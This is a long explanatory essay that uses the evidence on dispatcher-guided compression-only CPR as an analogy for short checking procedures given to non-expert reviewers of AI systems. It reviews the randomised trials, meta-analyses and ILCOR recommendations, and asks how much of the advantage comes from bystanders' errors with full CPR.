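# Compression-only CPR as a model for simple human oversight of AI by non-experts

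## What does CPR have to do with checking AI systems?

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is emergency treatment for a person whose heart has stopped. In full CPR, the rescuer presses repeatedly on the patient's chest and pauses regularly to breathe into their mouth. Compression-only CPR, also called hands-only CPR, leaves out the breaths. Emergency dispatchers teach it by phone to untrained callers, on the reasoning that callers may save more people by doing this shorter version well than by attempting full CPR and doing it badly.

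Many people now check the work of AI systems without being able to do that work themselves. If the reasoning about CPR is sound, they too might do better with a short procedure than with a thorough one. Whether the reasoning applies to them depends on some medical facts that are vague in the popular version of the CPR story, and on what kind of mistakes the checkers make.

### Cardiac arrest, the bystander and the dispatcher

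In a cardiac arrest, the heart unexpectedly stops beating. The American Heart Association's *Cardiac Arrest vs. Heart Attack* describes an electrical fault that makes the heart's rhythm irregular, so that it no longer pumps blood to the brain and other organs. Within seconds the person is unresponsive and either not breathing or only gasping, and without treatment they die within minutes. In a heart attack, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, and the patient is usually awake. A cardiac arrest can also begin with a lack of oxygen, as in drowning or choking. Doctors call this an asphyxial arrest, and the cause matters a good deal in deciding whether to give rescue breaths.

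Ambulance crews in the United States treat an estimated 356,000 adults a year for cardiac arrest outside hospital, according to *Part 7* (2025), the American Heart Association's guideline on adult basic life support. In a registry that covers a little over half the country's population, 10.5% of such patients in 2024 lived to leave hospital, and about 8.2% did so with good brain function. Most of the patients had collapsed at home, and bystanders gave CPR in 47.7% of cases.

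Chest compressions pump blood in place of the heart. The rescuer places the heel of one hand on the centre of the chest, puts the other hand on top, and pushes down at least 5 cm, 100 to 120 times a minute. Blood moves only while the rescuer keeps pushing. During a pause, the pressure that drives blood through the heart's arteries drops almost immediately, and the chance of restarting the heart drops with it.

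Breaths put oxygen into that blood. After a sudden electrical arrest, the blood still holds some oxygen, so compressions alone can circulate it at first. But the American Heart Association notes that the oxygen content falls as CPR goes on, which is a particular worry in asphyxial arrest. Giving breaths also has a drawback, because blood stops flowing while the rescuer pauses compressions. The current ratio is 30 compressions to 2 breaths (30:2), while older studies often used 15 to 2.

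Breaths are also harder to give. The rescuer has to tilt the patient's head back and lift the chin to open the airway, pinch the nose, make an airtight seal around the mouth, and blow just enough to make the chest rise. Blowing too much can push air into the stomach. Compressions are tiring and start to get shallower after 90 to 120 seconds, but a person can understand how to do them from a sentence or two.

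The American Heart Association's *AHA Telecommunicator CPR (T-CPR) Advisory* describes the caller as "often a bystander or family member, not a medical professional". In a 2015 American survey, only 18% of people had current CPR training.

The dispatcher, called a telecommunicator in American sources, has to find out whether the heart has stopped and then talk the caller through CPR. In most protocols, the dispatcher checks for a stopped heart by asking two questions, whether the person is conscious and whether the person is breathing normally (Orpet et al., 2015). If both answers are no, the coaching starts. The American Heart Association (2025) calls this rule "No-No-Go". The coaching also helps trained callers by reminding them of what they once learned, according to the American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR (T-CPR)*.

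The dispatcher doesn't ask the caller to feel for a pulse. The guideline reserves that check for health professionals, and even they often take too long and have trouble telling whether there is a pulse. Everyone else is meant to assume cardiac arrest from the two outward signs. That assumption will sometimes be wrong, but compressions rarely do serious harm to an unconscious person whose heart is beating, while withholding them from someone in arrest is usually fatal. Telephone CPR thus simplifies the procedure in two ways, by replacing the pulse check with a crude test and, for adults but not children, by leaving out the breaths.

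### What it means to oversee an AI system

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when they see a reason to. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding form is taking over when the system fails. Detecting the system's errors and deciding whether to override them is harder. The hardest form is relying on the system selectively enough that the person and machine together do better than either would alone.

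The word "oversight" is often used more loosely than that. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) objects that the European Union's AI Act assumes without evidence that oversight works, and leaves standards bodies to decide what oversight requires.

In practice, oversight consists of a few ordinary tasks, one of which is judging an answer. Companies that train language models pay raters to read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and those ratings guide the training. A rater with no medical background may have to choose between two answers about drug doses. Office staff do something similar when software scores a job applicant or a benefit claim and they accept or override the score, often with little idea of how the software produced it.

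Another task is approving an action. A coding agent is an AI system that writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. Before it deletes files or installs software, it may stop and show the command for the user to allow or refuse, but some users who allow it cannot understand the command.

People also oversee AI by watching a running system, where they have to notice trouble as it develops and stop it in time. Supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is the standard example, but anyone who leaves a coding agent running for an afternoon and checks on it now and then is doing a version of the same job.

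A person in any of these positions is a non-expert reviewer if they must judge an AI system's output or action but cannot do the task or fully check it alone. Gaube and colleagues want organisations to designate and train the people who do oversight. Much everyday checking barely qualifies as oversight by that standard.

Being a professional doesn't guarantee that someone can check an AI system, either. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines doctors who get 80% of diagnoses right supervising a hospital tool that gets 90% right, and asks how often they could tell its good answers from its bad ones. Because the tool outperforms them, the doctors are in something like the rater's position. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that let a weaker judge check the work of a more capable AI system. Many of these methods add components, such as a second AI system that criticises the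 first one's answer, whereas a short procedure removes steps.

### What the person needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

- Causal power: the person can change what happens. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking. A stop button that does not work gives the person only a "pseudo-option".
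- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and follow through. This includes staying attentive, so a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails the condition.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises an admissions tool and overrides high rankings for people of colour has power, knowledge and self-control, and is still useless as a safeguard.

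Sterz and colleagues' proposal is conceptual, not experimental. They base it on the aim of reducing risk and on philosophical accounts of moral responsibility. They deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", since that varies with the setting. They also leave competence out of the definition, though they doubt that a person without it could do the job.

A person who calls for help with a cardiac arrest meets the conditions rather well. The caller has causal power because they can press on the patient's chest. The dispatcher supplies most of the knowledge and presumably some of the composure, and the caller's intentions are seldom in doubt.

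A short list of steps helps a non-expert reviewer of AI less consistently. It won't help an office worker whose manager ignores every override. It may well help with attention, because a reviewer with two things to do is less likely to lose focus than one with twenty. Epistemic access is more difficult, because a reviewer can learn from a procedure where to look but still has to recognise a fault.

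A check that achieves little can also do harm. In-Mind reports that people feel more comfortable with an AI system when a human is involved, even when the human does not improve the results. Patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor has signed it, although the signature has not made it more accurate.

### Two kinds of mistake

Reviewers might be told to open the source that an AI system cites and compare it with the answer. A reviewer who skips this step, or glances at the source after already clicking "approve", has made an execution error, which means omitting, delaying or badly performing a step one has been told to do. Another reviewer might follow every step and read the source with care, but still approve a dangerous drug dose because the number doesn't look odd to a layperson. This is a knowledge error, because the reviewer lacked the knowledge to see the fault.

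Shallow compressions and long pauses are execution errors, but bystanders also make knowledge errors, most commonly mistaking gasping for normal breathing. In up to 40% to 60% of cardiac arrests outside hospital, the patient keeps gasping for a while. The gasps do not provide effective breathing, but they are a common reason bystanders decide that the heart has not stopped, according to the American Heart Association. These bystanders may have checked the patient correctly but did not know that gasping does not count as breathing.

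Dispatchers can help callers avoid mistaking gasping for normal breathing, because experts know about this mistake in advance and can build the answer into the procedure. Dispatchers ask whether the person is breathing *normally*, and the guideline treats gasping as a sign of cardiac arrest. A short procedure can therefore give a non-expert some expert knowledge if someone has foreseen the particular mistake. Cutting steps reduces execution errors because there are fewer steps to skip or do badly, but it gives the reviewer no new knowledge and may remove the step that would have exposed the fault.

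### The argument in steps

Two other comparisons between emergency medicine and AI concern the design of AI systems rather than the people who check them. *How Emergency Medicine Solves the Alignment Problem* (StrivingForLegibility, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that emergency medical technicians may perform only specific interventions, in specific situations, on behalf of a medical director. It suggests that designers of AI systems could borrow from this arrangement, with the AI system in the technician's role. Gonzalez's *BLS Before ALS*, which LessWrong rejected under its rule against machine-written posts, argues that AI developers should get basic functions right before advanced ones, as paramedics do with life support. AI has also been applied to resuscitation itself. The Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* describes an AI coach for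 bystanders that beat human dispatchers in every head-to-head comparison on real emergency calls.

Nobody appears to have published an argument that uses compression-only CPR to support short procedures for non-expert reviewers of AI. The argument is therefore still under examination, and its steps are listed below with the questions that test each one.

1. The full procedure gives better results than the short one if people do it correctly. In CPR the test is what rescue breaths add, and which patients come to harm without them. In AI oversight it is what a thorough check catches that a short one misses.
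2. Untrained people do the full procedure badly. For CPR one has to ask how much of any advantage of the short method comes from mistakes in carrying out the full one. For AI one has to ask what mistakes non-expert reviewers make, and whether they are mistakes of execution at all.
3. The short procedure loses less in untrained hands. Trials of dispatcher instructions bear on this for CPR, and trials of simple aids for reviewers bear on it for AI. How much less it must lose is a matter of arithmetic, and depends on how often people get the full procedure right.
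4. Therefore non-experts should get the short procedure. For AI this follows only if reviewers resemble bystanders in the ways that matter, and it is of practical use only if someone can specify what the short procedure contains and test it.

The argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps, because a short check can lose less to reviewers' mistakes than a full check and still catch fewer faults. In an invented example, a full check catches 90 of 100 faults when done properly, and a short check catches 60. Untrained reviewers' mistakes reduce the full check's total by 20 and the short check's by only 5, so the full check still catches 70 faults and the short check 55. Since the short check catches fewer faults when done properly, it has to lose much less to mistakes before it catches more than the full check.

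The argument also assumes that whoever shortens the procedure knows which part to keep. Compression-only CPR keeps the compressions because no blood moves without them. It is much less obvious which step is essential when checking an AI system's answer, or whether that step is the same for a rater comparing two answers and a user deciding whether to let a command run.

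## Do untrained bystanders save more lives with compression-only instructions?

Untrained bystanders probably save slightly more lives with compression-only instructions. Three randomised trials have compared telephone instructions with and without rescue breaths. In all three, more patients survived when the dispatcher told the caller to leave out the breaths, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers who pooled the trials disagree about whether the combined result is convincing, and the international body that recommends compression-only instructions bases its recommendation only partly on these trials.

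### The three trials

The first trial took place in Seattle, where many residents had learned CPR but bystanders still gave no CPR in almost half of witnessed cardiac arrests. Talking a caller through compressions and breaths could take 2.4 minutes. In *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation by chest compression alone or with mouth-to-mouth ventilation*, Hallstrom, Cobb and colleagues (2000) had dispatchers randomly give callers either the full instructions or instructions for compressions only, and counted the patients who left hospital alive.

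The setting may have favored compression-only instructions. Seattle's ambulances arrived in about four minutes on average, according to *Push hard, push fast, if you're downtown*, and the main analysis covered only patients whose arrest had a cardiac cause, who need breaths least in the first few minutes. Rea, Fahrenbruch and colleagues (2010) made this criticism in *CPR with Chest Compression Alone or with Rescue Breathing* and ran a larger trial with a broader mix of patients in London and two counties of Washington State.

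In Rea's trial, the dispatcher asked the usual two questions about consciousness and breathing, confirmed that the caller was willing to help, and then opened a sealed envelope. Some envelopes contained instructions for 50 compressions in a row, and the others for repeated cycles of two breaths followed by 15 compressions. Dispatchers opened 5,525 envelopes, but the analysis included only 1,941 patients. Of the rest, 1,992 turned out not to be in cardiac arrest, which shows how crude the dispatcher's test is. Ambulance crews found signs of irreversible death in another 1,060.

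Svensson, Bohm and colleagues ran the third trial across Sweden and reported it in *Compression-Only CPR or Standard CPR in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2010). It best matches the question here because the researchers excluded callers who already knew full CPR. According to Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018), they first planned for 2,213 patients in each group, enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points. They cut the target to 1,000 per group after CPR guidelines changed and practical difficulties arose, and analysed only 1,276 patients in total.

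| Trial | Patients | Survival, compression-only | Survival, full CPR | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallstrom and colleagues | 520 | 14.6% | 10.4% | 4.2 (−1.5 to 9.8) | 0.18 |
| Rea and colleagues | 1,941 | 12.5% | 11.0% | 1.5 (−1.4 to 4.4) | 0.31 |
| Svensson and colleagues | 1,276 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 1.7 (−1.2 to 4.6) | 0.29 |

Survival meant leaving hospital alive in the first two trials and being alive after 30 days in the third. Full CPR meant alternating 15 compressions with 2 breaths in all three trials.

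The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two instructions were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05, and these are all well above that. Each interval covers the true differences that fit the data reasonably well, and all three include zero.

The two methods may still differ. Rea and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference in survival of 3.5 percentage points, and Svensson and colleagues designed theirs to detect 3. If compression-only instructions save two more patients in every hundred, trials of this size would usually fail to detect it.

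Rea and colleagues also recorded brain function at two sites, where 14.4% of patients in the compression-only group left hospital with good brain function, against 11.5% in the group whose bystanders were told to give breaths as well (P=0.13). The gap was wider among patients whose arrest had a cardiac cause, at 18.9% against 13.5% (P=0.03). But the study compared many subgroups and outcomes, so one P value could easily fall below 0.05 by chance. Among patients with other causes, survival was slightly higher with breaths, though not significantly.

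### Adding the trials together

One trial can easily favour compression-only instructions by chance, but three trials are less likely to all do so. A meta-analysis takes this into account by calculating a weighted average of the trials' results. The average includes more patients than any single trial, so its confidence interval is narrower and can exclude "no difference" even when each trial's interval includes it.

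Hüpfl, Selig and Nagele (2010) did this calculation soon after the second and third trials were published. In the compression-only groups, 211 of 1,500 patients survived, compared with 178 of 1,531 in the full CPR groups. Cochrane's *Continuous chest compression versus interrupted chest compression for cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2017) reported almost the same result, with survival of 14% against 11.6%. The risk ratio was 1.21, meaning patients in the compression-only groups were 21% more likely to survive. The 95% confidence interval was 1.01 to 1.46, where 1 means no difference. Cochrane rated this evidence as high quality, but found no similar advantage when ambulance crews gave continuous compressions.

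If the estimate is right, dispatchers would save one extra life for every 41 cardiac arrests in which they give compression-only instructions. That would be a large gain from a change of script that costs nothing. But Hüpfl and colleagues' confidence interval for this figure runs from 20 to 1,250, and at the upper end the benefit almost disappears.

The result is also more fragile than Cochrane's rating suggests. The three trials analysed 3,737 patients, but both meta-analyses used only 3,031. About 2,450 of those were in the Seattle trial and Rea's trial, so fewer than 600 of the 1,276 Swedish patients can have been included. This is presumably because the meta-analyses counted survival to hospital discharge, whereas the Swedish trial's main outcome, as NEJM Clinician points out, was 30-day survival. Including all the Swedish patients and using their 30-day survival leaves the estimate almost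 unchanged but no longer statistically significant (risk ratio 1.20, confidence interval from just under 1.00 to 1.45).

Ashoor, Lillie and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Different Compression-to-Ventilation Methods for Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, used the longest follow-up available from each trial and found no significant difference for dispatcher-instructed CPR. Two reviews of the same trials, published in the same year, therefore disagreed on whether the difference was significant. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, since compression-only instructions probably help a little but there is too little data to be sure.

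### A strong recommendation on weak evidence

The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR) brings together resuscitation councils from around the world and reviews the evidence behind their guidelines. Its latest review of the subject is in Bray, Smyth and colleagues (2025), *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science*. The review included four randomised trials (the three above and a Swedish pilot) and six observational studies. The reviewers did not pool the studies because the risk of bias was too high and the studies differed too much. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low.

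They also marked the evidence down because nobody recommends 15:2 any more. This is a serious objection because a rescuer following 15:2 stops compressing twice as often as one following 30:2, so the old trials compared compression-only CPR with a version of full CPR that had more pauses than today's. Ashoor and colleagues pooled six cohort studies of ambulance crews and found survival about 2.5 percentage points higher with 30:2 than with 15:2. Those studies weren't randomised, and other parts of treatment probably changed along with the ratio. Still, the difference is as large as the whole advantage Cochrane found for compression-only instructions.

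The observational studies don't settle the question. The odds of survival with compressions alone were 5% higher in one study of 143,500 patients and 31% lower in another of 5,406. Goto, Funada and colleagues (2021), in *Dispatcher instructions for bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation and neurologically intact survival*, studied nearly 25,000 witnessed arrests in Japan and concluded that dispatchers should preferably teach 30:2. All of these results could be confounded by other differences between the groups that affect survival. For instance, a caller who manages to give breaths may be calmer or more skilled than one who doesn't.

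ILCOR strongly recommends that dispatchers give compression-only instructions for adults, despite the low certainty of this evidence. It grades the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. Certainty reflects how well the studies measure an effect, while the strength of a recommendation also depends on practicality, acceptability and what happens if the advice turns out to be wrong.

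Most of ILCOR's reasons concern whether people act at all. Bystander CPR more than doubles the chance of survival, so the difference between some CPR and none is far larger than any plausible difference between the two methods. People may be more willing to help if they don't have to put their mouth on a stranger's. Several regions saw more bystander CPR and better survival after dispatchers switched to compression-only or compression-focused instructions. ILCOR's *BLS 2112 DA CCO vs conventional CPR EtD*, the table of the task force's reasoning, adds that breaths are harder to teach during an emergency call. The task force judged the likely benefits and harms of leaving out breaths to be small, and concluded that the balance probably favours compression-only instructions.

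ILCOR suggests that bystanders who are "trained, able, and willing" give breaths with compressions, but this is a weak recommendation based on very low-certainty evidence. The American Heart Association's 2025 guideline similarly recommends compressions from everyone and considers it reasonable for trained people to add breaths, which may improve the outcome. It recommends compression-only CPR for rescuers who are untrained or unwilling to give breaths.

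ILCOR's two recommendations conflict when a trained person calls an ambulance. The caller should give breaths because they are trained, but the dispatcher should tell them to give compressions only. This is common because most bystander CPR happens with a dispatcher on the line, even when someone present is trained.

### When more people help

ILCOR's case depends heavily on getting more people to act, so evidence from whole populations matters. Sweden gradually added compression-only CPR to its guidelines, and in 2019 Gabriel Riva and others published a study of 30,445 witnessed cardiac arrests there between 2000 and 2017. Of these patients, 40% received no bystander CPR, 39% received full CPR and 20% received compressions only (Medical Xpress, 2019). Over the period, the rate of bystander CPR nearly doubled and the use of compression-only CPR rose sixfold, according to ISHN's *It increases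 survival when cardiac arrests happen outside of hospitals*.

TCTMD's *Hands-Only CPR for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Gaining Traction, With Good Results* reports that the adjusted odds of surviving 30 days were 2.6 times higher with full CPR than with no CPR, and 2.0 times higher with compressions alone. In a direct comparison, the odds were slightly higher with full CPR than with compressions alone (odds ratio 1.2, interval 1.1 to 1.4). The researchers still supported compression-only CPR as an option because it was associated with more people giving CPR and higher overall survival.

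A method that is worse for each patient can save more people if enough extra bystanders use it. If 5% of patients survived without CPR, the Swedish odds ratios would imply about 12% survival with full CPR and 9.5% with compressions alone. If 400 of 1,000 patients get full CPR and the rest get nothing, about 78 survive. For the same number to survive with compressions alone, about 620 of the 1,000 would have to get them. That would take roughly 50% more helpers, which is a large increase, though Sweden's overall rate of bystander CPR rose by more than that.

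This calculation relies on odds ratios that may be misleading. Swedish bystanders who gave breaths had probably taken a course, so they may also have started sooner and pressed harder. The improvement over time may also have other causes, such as public defibrillators and better hospital care. Survival did not always rise with the CPR rate, either. *Association between type of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation and survival* reports that the share of Swedish patients who got CPR before the ambulance came rose from 31% in 1990 to 76% in 2018, while survival stayed at around 10% for the last decade of that period.

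Arizona is the better-known success story for compression-only CPR. Health officials there promoted it to the public, and Bobrow and colleagues published the results in 2010. Adults who received compressions alone had 1.6 times the odds of surviving to leave hospital of those who received 30:2 (confidence interval 1.08 to 2.35, as given by Bray and colleagues). This is the opposite of the Swedish result, and it is hard to see how the same two methods could affect patients so differently. Nobody assigned the Arizona bystanders to a method, so the more likely explanation is that different kinds of people used each one. Those who gave compressions alone may have learned the method recently from the campaign, while some of those who gave breaths were relying on a course they took years ago.

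Similar evidence comes from Japan, where survival with good brain function rose as compression-only CPR spread across the country. The American Heart Association thinks this was probably because more people gave CPR.

Two recent trials suggest that more help does not always mean more survivors. In the HeartRunner trial, sending community first responders to cardiac arrests increased bystander CPR and defibrillation but did not significantly improve 30-day survival (European Society of Cardiology [ESC], 2026). The *RAndomized Cluster Evaluation of Cardiac ARrest Systems (RACE-CARS) trial* tested a broad programme in 62 North Carolina counties, including quicker recognition of cardiac arrest and systematic CPR instructions from dispatchers, and it did not increase survival either (Pkhakadze, 2026, *Community CPR and EMS intervention program did not increase survival*). Neither trial compared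 CPR with and without breaths, but if programmes of this size can't produce a clear gain in survival, a simpler script is unlikely to produce a large one.

### Testing the short method on trained bystanders

The Swedish trial TANGO2 addresses the overlap in ILCOR's advice. It covers witnessed arrests where someone at the scene has learned CPR. The dispatcher gives that person randomly assigned instructions, either for compressions alone or for standard CPR, with 2 breaths after every 30 compressions. *Compression-Only or Standard Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation for Trained Laypersons* (Riva, Boberg and colleagues, 2024) reports on the pilot phase, which had 1,250 patients. One day later, 28.6% of the compression-only group and 28.4% of the standard CPR group were alive.

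The two groups' results are nearly identical, but there are two reasons for caution. In each group, 16% to 19% of cases switched to the other method, which makes any real difference harder to detect. One-day survival is also a poor guide to the final outcome. In Svensson's trial, more than a fifth of the patients were alive after a day, but fewer than a tenth were alive after 30 days.

The main trial should give a better answer. It aims to enroll 3,260 patients and will measure 30-day survival, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Compression Only CPR Versus Standard CPR in Out-Of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. It is a non-inferiority trial, so it mainly tests whether compression-only CPR is at worst slightly less effective than standard CPR, but it will also test whether it is better. Sites in northern Italy joined in 2025, and the trial was still recruiting in May 2026, according to TrialX's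 copy of the registration. DecenTrialz lists a total duration of 626 weeks, or about twelve years. The first patients entered in January 2017, so results may not come before 2029. ILCOR expects to revisit its recommendation when the results are available.

TANGO2 excludes bystanders who have never learned CPR, because guidelines already say they should give compressions only. Even after TANGO2 finishes, there will be no large randomised trial comparing compression-only CPR with 30:2 CPR when untrained bystanders perform it, and the guidelines have made such a trial hard to run.

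### Is "outperforms" the right word?

In the dispatcher trials, researchers randomised the instructions callers heard, so a caller who heard the full instructions and gave up still counted in the full CPR group. The trials therefore measure the effect of giving ordinary callers each set of instructions, including the effect of any mistakes they make. They can't establish that compression-only CPR is the better treatment, which is what people usually mean when they say it "outperforms" full CPR.

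For that purpose, "outperforms" is defensible as a best guess. About two more adults in every hundred survived with compression-only instructions than with instructions to alternate 15 compressions with 2 breaths (15:2). "Outperforms" is too strong for the comparison with 30:2, and nothing so far supports it for trained bystanders.

The evidence against serious harm is stronger than the evidence for a benefit. In the two larger trials, the lower ends of the confidence intervals put survival with compression-only instructions at most about 1.5 percentage points below survival with standard instructions. A method that is quicker to teach, that more people are willing to use, and that loses at most one or two more lives in a hundred can be a sensible choice even if it isn't the better treatment. The same reasoning can support short AI checks, provided that the worst case for a short check is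 similarly small.

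## How much of the advantage comes from mistakes in carrying out the full method?

Mistakes, along with the time it takes to explain a longer procedure, probably account for most of the advantage. It is too small and uncertain to divide up precisely.

Compression-only instructions could save more lives because more callers might start chest compressions, start them sooner, and interrupt them less often. The breaths they skip might also have failed anyway, because an untrained person may not get much air into the patient's lungs.

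Compression-only CPR could also have an advantage even if nobody made mistakes, because the blood still holds oxygen at first and even perfect early breaths may add little. For AI oversight, an advantage that comes from mistakes in the full method supports giving short procedures to people who make mistakes with long ones. But if the breaths were never much use, the lesson is only to drop useless steps, which applies to experts as well.

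### Getting to the first compression

In the Seattle trial by Hallstrom and colleagues, dispatchers got through the complete instructions in 81% of calls when the instructions were compression-only, but only 62% when they included breaths. The compression-only instructions also took 1.4 minutes less to complete, which is roughly a third of the about four minutes before the ambulance arrived.

Rea and colleagues listened to the recordings of their calls to find out how far each caller got.

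| Furthest point the caller reached | Compression-only instructions | Full CPR instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Heard only the preliminary instructions | 14.6% | 13.2% |
| Heard how to give breaths, gave none | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Gave breaths but no compressions | 0% | 5.1% |
| Heard how to compress, did not do it | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Gave compressions | 80.5% | 72.7% |
| Unknown | 1.7% | 1.7% |

In both groups, about one caller in seven never got past the preliminary steps, so a shorter script didn't help them. The difference between the groups arose almost entirely at the breaths, where one in ten callers in the full CPR group stalled. Half of those callers gave breaths, which are harder to do, but never went on to the compressions that move blood.

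The extra callers who reached compressions can explain some of the difference in survival, but probably not all of it. If compressions double a patient's chance of survival, the extra 7.8% of callers who gave them would have raised survival by about half a percentage point, while the whole gap in Rea's trial was 1.5 points. When Rea and colleagues compared only patients whose callers reached compressions, the differences in favour of the short method were typically larger. The callers left in the full CPR group had all got past the breaths, so they were if anything the more capable ones. Unless this is chance, something after the first compression also favoured the short method.

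The stalling came from the order of Rea's full script as well as its length. The script began with the breaths, so a caller who balked at them had done nothing useful yet. A script can begin with the compressions instead. In *Providing the best chest compression quality*, Rössler, Goschin and colleagues (2020) gave 84 laypeople a manikin and a flowchart. Half of them got a chart showing only compressions, and the other half got one showing 30 compressions followed by two breaths. The two groups took 51 and 53 seconds to start compressing. They were reading a chart, and a dispatcher would still need time to explain the breaths. But putting the compressions first seems to remove much of the delay while keeping the breaths.

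### Stopping to give breaths

The American guidelines of 2000 told a lone rescuer to give "two quick breaths" after every 15 compressions. Heidenreich, Higdon and colleagues tested whether 53 first-year medical students could do this straight after a CPR course (*Single-rescuer cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, 2004). The two breaths took them 14 seconds on average. They managed 43 compressions a minute, about half the goal of 80, compared with 113 when they compressed without stopping. Six months later they managed 49 with breaths and 91 without. Earlier manikin studies had found that laypeople stopped for about 16 seconds to give the two breaths.

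At 100 compressions a minute, 15 compressions take nine seconds. A rescuer who then stops for 16 seconds is pressing on the chest only 36% of the time. With 30 compressions between pauses, the share rises to 53%, and if the rescuer also cuts the pause to five seconds, it rises to 78%. Doubling the number of compressions raises this share as much as halving the pause, without requiring more skill, so the change to 30:2 fixed part of the full method's weakness.

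Experiments on pigs suggest that pauses this long can be fatal. Kern and colleagues (2002), in *Importance of continuous chest compressions during cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, stopped the hearts of 30 pigs, waited three minutes and then gave 12 minutes of CPR. Half the pigs got cycles of 15 compressions and 2 breaths, with a 16-second pause for the breaths to imitate a lone layperson. A day later, 2 of those 15 were alive with normal brain function, compared with 12 of the 15 that got compressions without a break.

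Ewy, Zuercher and colleagues (2007), in *Improved Neurological Outcome With Continuous Chest Compressions*, repeated the comparison with 30:2 and the same 16-second pause. Of the pigs given full CPR, 13 of 31 (42%) survived with normal brain function, compared with 23 of 33 (70%) given continuous compressions. The full CPR groups received about half as many compressions (385 against 746), and the pressure driving blood through their hearts' arteries was lower. The researchers also varied the wait before CPR from three to six minutes. Fewer pigs recovered well after longer waits, which is some evidence that starting sooner matters too.

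Failed breaths can't explain these results. The researchers blew air straight into a tube in each pig's windpipe, so it presumably reached the lungs. The same laboratory had compared continuous compressions with 15:2 when the two breaths took only four seconds, and found the methods equally effective. The pigs therefore apparently didn't need the breaths, and the long pause to give them must have caused the great harm seen here.

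That separates the two explanations better than any of the human trials do, but the pigs were a favourable case for leaving out breaths because their hearts had stopped for electrical reasons and the tube kept their airways open. According to *Airway management and ventilation techniques in resuscitation during advanced life support*, compressions move some air in and out if the airway is open, particularly when the patient gasps. An unconscious person without a tube may not have an open airway. One research group, at the University of Arizona, ran both the pig experiments and the test on medical students, so independent replication would be useful.

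Evidence from real emergencies is less alarming. *Duration of ventilations during cardiopulmonary resuscitation by lay rescuers and first responders* (Beesems and colleagues, 2013) analysed 199 defibrillator recordings from cardiac arrests. The median pause for two breaths was seven seconds, half what the medical students needed, and 83% of rescuers took less than ten. A quarter of the patients survived with their brain function intact. Patients whose rescuers paused for longer did no worse, after adjusting for other differences.

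This is a real problem for the theory that pauses cause the harm, but it doesn't refute it. All of these rescuers had taken a standard course, and some were professional first responders. Few paused for close to 16 seconds, so the study provides little evidence about pauses of that length. It also had only 49 survivors, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

### The short method is more tiring

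Pauses for breaths also rest the rescuer's arms. In *A randomized cross-over study of the quality of cardiopulmonary resuscitation among females*, all the women completed ten minutes of 30:2, but three could not continue hands-only CPR beyond five or six minutes, which they blamed on exertion and joint pain. Average compression depth during hands-only CPR fell from 42 mm early on to 36 mm at the end, and the average compression rate was lower than with 30:2.

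The rescuer's age may matter. Rössler and colleagues recount that Heidenreich's group found students gave significantly more correct compressions over nine minutes when they left out the breaths. When the group later tested elderly people, they gave more adequate compressions with standard CPR in every minute except the first. The only person at home with the patient may well be an elderly spouse.

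Rössler and colleagues expected full CPR to produce more compressions of the right depth. Over five minutes, the full CPR group averaged 79 compressions between 5 and 6 cm deep and the compression-only group averaged 63, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P=0.39). The compression-only group gave far more compressions in total, 395 against 278, but most compressions in both groups were the wrong depth. The full CPR group spent 130 of the 300 seconds not compressing, compared with 72 seconds for the compression-only group.

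Everyone in the trial had a flowchart, so it is hard to say whether it helped people carry out the full method. The full CPR group still lost time to pauses, but the pauses seem to have been fairly short. After the first compression, the group stopped for about 77 seconds in total, or roughly eight seconds per pause if they paused after every 30 compressions. That is close to what Beesems and colleagues recorded among trained rescuers, although about half of Rössler's participants had taken a CPR course at some point. The trial measured compressions, so we can't tell from it whether any air would have reached a patient.

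People evidently make mistakes with the short method too. Someone who only has to do chest compressions can still press too gently, and their compressions will get worse as they tire. This may not matter much in cities with fast ambulances, but a rural caller could wait 15 minutes for help.

### What happens when professionals do it

If the short method works better because laypeople pause for too long, its advantage should disappear among people who can give two breaths quickly. *Trial of Continuous or Interrupted Chest Compressions during CPR* (Nichol, Leroux and colleagues, 2015) came closest to testing this. It randomly assigned groups of ambulance and fire services in the United States and Canada to continuous compressions or 30:2, and switched each group to the other method twice a year. Among 23,711 patients, 9.0% survived to leave hospital with continuous compressions and 9.7% with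 30:2 (P=0.07). Cochrane adds that slightly fewer patients in the continuous group survived to hospital admission (24.6% against 25.9%), a statistically significant difference.

So the advantage did disappear, and it may even have reversed. But crews in the continuous group also gave ten breaths a minute without stopping compressions, according to *Resuscitation Outcomes Consortium (ROC) Trial Of Continuous Compressions Versus Standard CPR*, a description of the trial from NHLBI, the American institute that funded it. This was not compression-only CPR. An ambulance crew can do it because one person squeezes air through a mask while another presses on the chest. Both groups of patients were supposed to get breaths, so the trial tested only whether crews should stop compressing to give them.

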